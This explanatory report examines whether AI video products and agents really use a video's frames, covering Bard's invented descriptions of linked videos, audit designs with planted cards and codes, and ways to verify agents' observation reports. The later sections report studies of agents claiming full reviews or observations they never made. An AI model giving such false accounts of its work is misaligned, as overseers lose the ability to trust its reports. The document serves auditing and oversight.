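A small trial in late December 2023 came closer to addressing that question. The GDELT Project, which compiles data on world news coverage, asked Bard, the Google chatbot later renamed Gemini, about particular videos. Google had recently enabled Bard to retrieve the transcripts and metadata of YouTube videos, and had upgraded it to a model called Gemini Pro. The project's *Multimodal Generative AI Experiments* describes the results.

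Bard refused to describe two videos without captions, and its error message listed a missing caption file as one of several possible reasons. These refusals alone are weak evidence that Bard depended on captions, because it also refused to describe three recorded talks, apparently due to their topics.

Testers asked Bard about the music video for Katy Perry's "Roar". It first described the singer in a chair and, on a second attempt, trapped in a cage. The testers then told it to describe the video without using YouTube, and it again produced cages, a jungle and a mountaintop. Bard evidently did not need the video to write such a description, and could have combined text it had read with invented details.

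The testers chose a Playboi Carti video that was only two weeks old to reduce the role of memory. When they asked about its visuals, Bard described a dark, futuristic nightclub, a throne, a black Lamborghini and a fight. None of it resembled the actual video. Bard had apparently described a typical rap video based on the lyrics and title, much as models asked about an X-ray they haven't been given describe a typical one.

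Bard also made factual errors that the video's images could have helped correct. In three attempts to summarize a talk by GDELT's founder, Kalev Leetaru, it attributed the talk to a woman named Megan Smith. Its output never indicated that it was working only from text.

The trial covered a few videos and reported no error rates. It shows that a product could present invented visuals as a description of a linked video, but it is weak evidence about current products, which use newer models and may receive different inputs.

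### How current products handle a video link

Google's own products now treat the same YouTube link in several ways. The table summarizes its documentation.

| Product | What it uses from a linked video | Does it use frames? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini API, default mode | One frame per second, plus sound | Yes |
| Gemini API, agentic mode | Frames, sound or transcript, as the model chooses | Sometimes |
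| Gemini app | "Public information from YouTube" | Not stated |
| Ask YouTube on the watch page | Information from YouTube and the web | Not stated |
| Gemini Notebook | Transcript only | No |

The API, which developers use to build their own applications, has the most detailed documentation. The descriptions of the consumer products are too vague to establish whether the models receive the picture. Google's help page for the Gemini app doesn't specify whether "public information" includes it. Google's *Learn more about Ask YouTube on the watch page when viewing videos* explains that language models generate the answers, but not what part of the video they receive.

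Android Authority, a technology news site, reported that Gemini's "Ask about this video" feature worked by adding the video's closed captions to the prompt, so it could miss anything not said aloud. Doshi and Lučić wrote in September 2026 that the planned agentic mode would give Ask YouTube answers "grounded in the visuals", and that the Gemini app would get the mode "soon". This suggests that both products will use frames more, but doesn't establish what either used before. Even after the change, the model may use the transcript instead of frames for a particular question.

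### Reports from users

Individual complaints can illustrate how these products fail, but not how often. In *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, Lalitmehta described giving Gemini a link to a podcast about the businessman Vijay Mallya and receiving a summary of a video about starting an AI agency. Someone who replied tried the same prompt and got the right video, and Lalitmehta later couldn't reproduce the error either. A faulty lookup could have caused the error, in which case Gemini may have accurately summarized the wrong video.

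In May 2026, TikTok cut back a feature that generated descriptions of videos, after users shared absurd results. Ada Derana's *TikTok scales back AI-generated video descriptions after absurd errors* (2026) reports that only some users in the United States and the Philippines had the feature, and that TikTok limited it to suggesting similar products. One summary described a ballroom dance as "a person repeatedly striking their head with a rubber chicken", according to the Namibian Sun. The model could have made this error because it never received the frames, or because it received them and misread the movement. People are more likely to share a ridiculous description than a dull but accurate one.

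Products can also change between tests. A user who posted *Add native MP4/video analysis to ChatGPT* on OpenAI's forum reported that video uploads had worked on August 17, 2026, but failed four days later, while screenshots still worked. An audit therefore needs to record the date of each test as well as the model's name.

### What an outside auditor can't see

An outsider usually sees only the link submitted and the answer returned. If the answer is wrong, the product may have retrieved the wrong video, received only part of the right one, or misinterpreted what it received. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello acknowledge that they couldn't separate errors in choosing a video from errors in describing it. A correct answer may have come from the frames, the captions, a web page or the model's training.

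Developers who use the API can also see token counts. In one test by APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, the response for a ten-second clip listed 660 video tokens and a few text tokens. That matches ten frames at Google's lower rate of 66 tokens each, so the count is useful evidence that the video arrived. According to APIYI's documentation, a response without a video entry means the video didn't arrive.

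In agentic mode, an auditor can't tell from the token count whether the model loaded any frames, because Google combines the tokens for frames, sound and transcripts into a single total for tool use. The consumer apps normally don't show users token counts.

*Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes a similar limit in a study of AI companions, which are chatbots that remember earlier conversations. The study compared a companion's statements about itself with its logs and source code, and classified each statement as supported, contradicted or unresolved. The operator and researchers with access can run this check, but ordinary users can't. The "unresolved" category would also be useful in audits of video products. The Gemini audit counted details missing from the text as unsupported, although some of them should have been marked unresolved because the text wasn't enough to judge them.

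### A test with new videos

Outsiders can still learn a great deal by making new videos whose pictures and words disagree, so that each source a system might use leads to a different answer. Earlier experiments with conflicting text and sound tested models directly in this way, but testing a product would also cover how it handles a link.

Suppose an auditor films a person holding up a card with a random two-digit number, and asks the product what number is printed on it. Four kinds of video would separate the main possibilities:

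| Number on the card | Number in the speech | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 47 | 82 | Whether the product follows the picture or the words |
| 47 | None | Whether it can get the number from the picture |
| Blank card | 82 | Whether it presents a spoken number as one it saw |
| Blank card | None | Whether it invents a number |

There are 90 two-digit numbers, so a product that guessed at random would be right about 1% of the time. Two correct answers in a row, on different videos where the number isn't spoken, would happen by luck about once in 8,100 attempts. Showing that a product fails takes more videos, because even if it reads none of 30 cards correctly, its true success rate on such cards could still be as high as about 10%.

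An answer of 47 to the first video is strong evidence that the picture reached the model and determined the answer. An answer of 82 is harder to interpret, because models sometimes receive a picture but answer from the words instead. If a product that answers 82 also fails on the second video, it probably receives no usable frames. If it succeeds on the second video, it can use frames, but for the first video it either ignored them or didn't load them because the transcript seemed sufficient. An outsider can't tell which happened, but in both cases the product reported a spoken number as a printed one.

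The card should stay in view for several seconds, since a product that samples one frame per second could miss a card shown only briefly. The title, description and file name must not contain either number. Videos without a spoken number should still include speech on another subject, because Gemini Notebook rejects videos with no speech. Google also warns that Gemini Notebook may be unable to import a video uploaded less than 72 hours earlier, so a failed import on the first day would be inconclusive.

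The auditor should ask each question in a new conversation and repeat it, because Bard's summaries of the same video varied widely. A card tests only whether a product can read a still picture. To test whether it follows events, the auditor could film someone moving a cup to the left while saying that it is going to the right, and then film the reverse. The cup's starting and final positions should vary between videos so that no single frame reveals the direction.

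## Checking an agent's report of what it observed

A person who runs an agent can check more than an outside auditor can, because the agent's software can record every tool the agent used and what each tool returned. A one-sentence final report such as "I watched the recording and saw the driver drop a box" makes several claims, some of which may be true while others are false.

### The four claims in an observation report

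Suppose the recording is ten minutes of footage from a loading dock. The sentence then makes claims about access, coverage, perception and basis:

| Claim | What it means | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Pictures from the recording reached the agent | The file never arrived, or a tool returned only a transcript |
| Coverage | Those pictures include the moment the box fell | The sampling skipped that moment |
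| Perception | The pictures show the driver dropping the box | The agent misread them, and the driver was putting the box down |
| Basis | The agent's statement comes from those pictures | The agent relied on a caption, a file name or its expectations about loading docks |

Delivery has two parts, access and coverage. Perception is about whether the description is true, and basis is about whether it depended on the video.

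A report's wording may not show that the agent failed to access the video. An agent that received no footage may still describe a typical loading dock, and one that received only a transcript may claim to have seen what it read. Tool names can also mislead. *Work2Skill* (2026), a system that turns recordings of people using software into skills for agents, has a tool called "watch_video" that takes timestamped stills from a chosen interval, up to a limit. An agent that uses this tool and then reports having watched the video may have received only a few stills.

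An agent can end up relying on a description of the video instead of its frames even when every tool works as intended. *AgentVidBench* (2026) describes an agent whose planning model has two tools. One uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to inspect part of the video, and the other returns a transcript. The planning model never sees the frames itself, so it can't check Gemini's description against them.

### When sampling skips the event

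If software takes n evenly spaced frames from a recording of length L, an event of length d appears in at least one of them with probability

P = min(1, d × n / L)

With 32 evenly spaced frames from a ten-minute video, the frames are about 19 seconds apart. If the timing of a two-second event is unrelated to the timing of the frames, the event has about an 11% chance of appearing in one. The table gives the chances for other frame counts and events.

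| Frames from ten minutes | Seconds between frames | 0.9-second event (%) | 2-second event (%) | 10-second event (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18.8 | 5 | 11 | 53 |
| 64 | 9.4 | 10 | 21 | 100 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 45 | 100 | 100 |
| 600 | 1.0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |

One frame may not be enough to tell a dropped box from one the driver put down. It takes 600 frames to guarantee that two of them fall within a two-second event.

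Sparse sampling makes reports that something didn't happen especially unreliable. With 32 frames, an agent would miss a two-second event 89% of the time, so its failure to see one is very weak evidence that none occurred.

Agents can improve their coverage by sampling the video again. *Joint Latent Reasoning and Observation for Agentic Video Understanding* (2026) uses one tool that takes 64 frames from the whole video and others that take 16 from a chosen interval. Sixteen frames from the half-minute containing the event are less than two seconds apart, so at least one would show it. But the 64-frame overview may not give the agent a reason to choose that half-minute.

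Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Video Agents*, measured how much it helps models to re-examine a video. They wrote 1,000 questions about clips of about 36 to 60 seconds, in which the decisive moment typically lasted 0.9 seconds. Five models started with one frame per second and could request close-ups or clips at up to 24 frames per second. Their accuracy was 3.0 to 14.2 points higher than with a single pass. Each question stated where in the clip to look, so the gain could be smaller when an agent has to find the moment itself.

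Qwen 3.7 Flash gained the least. It stopped after the first round on 55.7% of the question groups, often before the footage it had requested came back. Someone reading a log that lists only an agent's requests could therefore think the agent saw footage it never received.

Looking again can also make an answer worse, so an agent's revised account is not automatically better than its first. With the extra tools, Qwen 3.7 Flash got wrong 20.6% of the questions it had answered correctly in a single pass, compared with 5.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On another benchmark, Video-MME-v2, Qwen 3.7 Flash corrected 250 wrong answers but also changed 250 correct answers to wrong ones.

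### How agents did on Video-Index

Song and colleagues selected difficult questions after auditing 115 benchmarks. These questions provide good evidence that some agents base their answers on video. Five agents could use software tools on copies of the videos with two frames per second, up to 1,024 frames in total.

| | With video (%) | Blind (%) | Visual gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.3 | 18.7 | 60.6 |
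| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71.5 | 20.7 | 50.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6 | 24.9 | 45.7 |
| Human volunteers | 55.0 | 17.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 23.9 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 22.5 | 17.5 | 5.0 |

GPT-6 Astra could guess few of the answers, so most of its score must have come from the videos. The human score is less precise than it looks. Volunteers scored 56%, 68%, 56% and 40% on the four groups of questions. Those percentages are possible if they answered 25 questions per group, but not if they gave one answer to each of the 210 questions. If they answered 100 questions in total, their average has a margin of error of about ten points, still much less than GPT-6 Astra's 24-point lead.

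Tools raised Claude Opus 5's accuracy by 19.8 points on matched questions. Its overall score rose by only 13.8 points, from 56.8% to 70.6%, perhaps because failed agent runs count as wrong in that score. The version without tools received at most 512 reduced frames, while the agent had up to 1,024 and could enlarge details, so the gain may come partly from having more visual information and not only from choosing where to look.

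The execution logs show that the three leading agents inspected videos in different ways. All figures except the percentages are medians per question.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Seconds | 57 | 200 | 205 |
| Images produced | 8 | 79 | 25 |
| Images viewed | not recorded | 12 | 13 |
| Sessions that extracted every stored frame (%) | 35.0 | 72.2 | 26.3 |
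| Sessions with crops or enlargements (%) | 11 | 74 | 84 |
| Accuracy on videos over ten minutes (%) | 67.1 | 50.9 | 46.6 |

Claude Fable 5.1 typically produced 79 images but viewed 12. It may still have seen many frames, because all three agents combined frames into grids in almost every session. A log entry for extracting a frame proves only that the image was saved to disk, so confirming that the model had access to the frame requires a record of which images entered its input.

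On videos over ten minutes, GPT-6 Astra answered more accurately than Claude Fable 5.1 even though it produced far fewer images, a median of 53 compared with 1,060.

Any two of the three agents gave the same answer to about four in five questions, although they used the same sampling strategy on fewer than half. Agreement is some evidence that an answer is right, but agents can make the same mistake. For example, when asked how many price tags a shopper touched after closing a drawer, all three answered one, but the correct answer is four.

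An agent's report in its own words may also be less accurate than its multiple-choice answers. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) had agents search videos without seeing the answer options, then revealed the options for the final choice. On the long-video benchmark LVBench, an agent called Active Video Perception chose correctly 77.6% of the time, about as often as when it had the options from the start. Its written answers from the same searches were right 47.2% or 38.9% of the time, depending on which model graded them. Guessing among the options and strict grading probably explain some of the gap. Piercy and colleagues also corrected 20.5% of LVBench's answer key, so some apparent errors in other tests may have been correct observations.

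### Direct measurements of false observation reports

Few studies directly measure how often agents misreport what they saw on a screen or in a recording. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It studies agents that operate software by looking at screenshots, and four of its eight error types concern perception, such as seeing a button that doesn't exist or misreading the state of the screen. But it measures error rates on cases chosen because agents are prone to fail on them, and it judges individual steps instead of final reports, so its rates can't show how often a user would receive a false account.

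*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 45 of 339 inaccurate claims (13.3%) as misreported observations. In one case, an agent reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, but the directory listing showed 10.

The best measurement of false coverage claims concerns files instead of video. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of documents or code, and compared their reports with their tool logs. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent read no part of at least one file. In 80.4% of those runs, it claimed a full review or didn't disclose the gap.

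The standard for coverage was lenient, since one line unique to a file was enough, which is like counting a video as watched after one frame. Even so, agents falsely claimed a full review in 409 runs and covered every file in only 366, so at most 47% of their claims of a full review were true. Agents that made false claims missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

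These rates may not carry over to video. An agent can compare a list of files with the ones it opened, but a video tool may not show how much of a recording the sampling left out. The agent could then misstate how much it covered without contradicting its own record.

*VideoSEAL* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two video agents, VideoAgent and DrVideo, gave correct answers that their records didn't support. The first test checked whether the agent had retrieved any part of the video that overlapped enough with the footage marked as evidence. In the second, a language model judged whether the tool outputs supported the answer. Beyond the first few steps, longer runs were only slightly more likely to have reached the right part of the video, while support for the answers fell steadily.

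Qiu and colleagues attribute the decline to pressure to commit to an answer as the record grows longer and noisier. Difficult questions probably also lead to longer searches, which could produce the same pattern. To address the decline, they use one model to plan the search and another to inspect the frames, and allow an answer only when the inspecting model rates the visual evidence as sufficient. This improved both the accuracy of the answers and how well the evidence supported them.

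### Five practical checks and their costs

The checks below don't rely on asking the agent whether it is sure, because models' accounts of their own behavior are unreliable.

| Check | What it mainly tests | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log of what each tool returned | Access and coverage | Storage |
| Timestamp with the frame attached | Perception | A person's time for each claim |
| Blind rerun | Basis | One or more text-only runs |
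| Swapped video | Basis | One or more full runs |
| Planted visual detail | Access, coverage and basis | Preparing the video, plus a full run |

The log is the best place to start, because an agent that received no pictures can't have seen anything. The software that runs the tools, not the agent, should write the log. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes receipts signed with a key the model doesn't have, so that the model can't forge a record of a tool call that never happened. A receipt contains a hash of the tool's output, a short fingerprint that reveals later changes. An auditor still needs the output itself to tell whether it was a picture or a transcript.

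According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), full screenshots for a thousand transfers of information take hundreds of megabytes to gigabytes, compared with about half a megabyte for text pointers. For a saved recording, it is usually enough to log the file's hash and the exact frame times, because an auditor can extract the frames again. For a changing screen, the software has to save the picture when the agent sees it, because nobody can retrieve it later.

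The evaluation agent in *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (2026) stores every tool call with its verdict. Its software also adds each extracted frame to the model's next input, and an auditor should check for this step.

A valid log can still fail to support the agent's statement. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone could attach a genuine citation or log to a claim from a different run. The paper's system links each claim to the steps and source behind it, and it detected 1,275 of 1,280 such substitutions. It treats whether the source supports the claim as a separate question.

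Timestamps help a person check an agent's report. The agent should give a time for each important observation, and separate software should extract the frame from the original file. For an action such as dropping a box, a few seconds of video are better than one still. Checking a claim this way usually takes about a minute, but it can't confirm that nothing happened elsewhere in the video. The agent may also have taken a correct time from a transcript, so the check can show that the box fell without proving that the agent saw it.

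*OmniEye* (2026), a system for searching police body-camera footage, builds this check into its reports. The agent may cite a stretch of footage only after running the model on it again with the user's question, and each citation links to the footage. The agent can rerun the model at most six times per question. The model receives sound as well as frames, so a citation doesn't prove that an observation came from the picture.

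A blind rerun repeats the request and any accompanying text without the video. If the agent mentions a dropped box in six of ten reruns, the original report is weak evidence that it saw one. Ten reruns use far fewer tokens than one run with the video, since ten minutes of frames can take more than 150,000 tokens and a short request perhaps a few hundred.

The evaluator can swap in footage from the same dock on a day when the driver carried the box safely. If the agent again reports a dropped box, it is probably relying on the request or its expectations. An unrelated video is easier to find, but the agent may notice that it doesn't fit the question. Even with the wrong video, some answers will be correct by luck or from general knowledge. *VIEWCRAFT* (2026) used a "wrong-film" test to estimate the share of such answers at 19%, with an interval of 11% to 30%.

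Reruns also need a control, because agents often change their answers even when the evidence is the same. AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, reran the final steps of a video agent on 1,258 questions. The answer changed in 63.9% of reruns when they scrambled the retrieved frames and in 34.6% when they left the frames intact. Without the reruns on intact frames, an evaluator might have attributed every change to the scrambling.

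Their check is more reliable for an agent's average behavior than for a single report. With three reruns of each kind, a question with these average rates has a difference of 0.29 and a standard deviation of

√[(0.639 × 0.361 + 0.346 × 0.654) / 3] ≈ 0.39

The noise is larger than the effect. Three reruns of each kind already require six answers and an average of about 16 descriptions of the retrieved evidence. Ten reruns of each kind would lower the standard deviation to about 0.21 but require 20 answers and about 54 descriptions.

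### Why a detail that is hard to guess is strong evidence

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a detail in an agent's report suggests that the agent received the relevant frames:

likelihood ratio = P(detail reported, given the frames) / P(detail reported, without the frames)

Multiplying the odds before reading the report by this ratio gives the odds afterward. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% probability that the frames reached the agent, which is odds of 1 to 1. The auditor then checks three details against the footage and finds them all true. The probabilities in this table are illustrative:

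| Detail in the report | Chance with frames (%) | Chance without frames (%) | Likelihood ratio | Updated probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver wore a safety vest | 95 | 60 | 1.6 | 61 |
| The driver wore one red glove | 70 | 1 | 70 | 99 |
| The trailer's number was 4471 | 80 | 0.01 | 8,000 | 99.99 |

The probabilities in the last column apply to each detail separately. The vest adds little evidence, because an agent imagining a loading dock would often mention one. The trailer number is strong evidence, because a random guess at four digits has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

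Five plausible details, each with a ratio of 1.6, would give a combined ratio of about 10 if they were independent. They usually aren't, because an agent that imagines a typical loading dock may get the vest, the pallets and the forklift right together. A long, ordinary description can therefore be weaker evidence than one unusual detail.

The same calculation works for benchmark answers. On Video-Index, GPT-6 Astra answered 79.3% of questions correctly with the video and 18.7% without it, so a correct answer was 4.2 times as likely when it had the video. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 22.5% with the video and 17.5% without it, a ratio of only 1.3, so a correct answer from it is weak evidence that it had the video.

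A detail can also be hard to guess because it contradicts expectations. One Video-Index clip shows a butterfly's emergence in reverse, and the question offers only the forward and backward versions as answers. The three leading agents chose the backward version, while all nine open models and Claude Opus 5 without tools chose the forward one.

Leaks can make a detail much weaker evidence than the number of possible guesses suggests. If there is a 5% chance that the trailer number appeared in a file name or transcript and the agent copied it, the ratio falls from 8,000 to about 16. More digits wouldn't help, since the agent could copy those too. Before relying on such a detail, the auditor should check whether it appears in any text the agent received.

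The trailer number also doesn't show that the agent saw the box fall, because the trailer may be visible throughout the recording. To test coverage, an evaluator can add a random three-digit code to a copy of the video, change it every ten seconds, and ask which code was visible when the box fell. A running clock would be less useful, because the agent could work out the reading from a timestamp. An agent given only 32 frames would miss the right code about 47% of the time. A correct code is strong evidence that the agent received a frame from the right ten seconds, but someone still has to check the footage to see whether the driver dropped the box or put it down.
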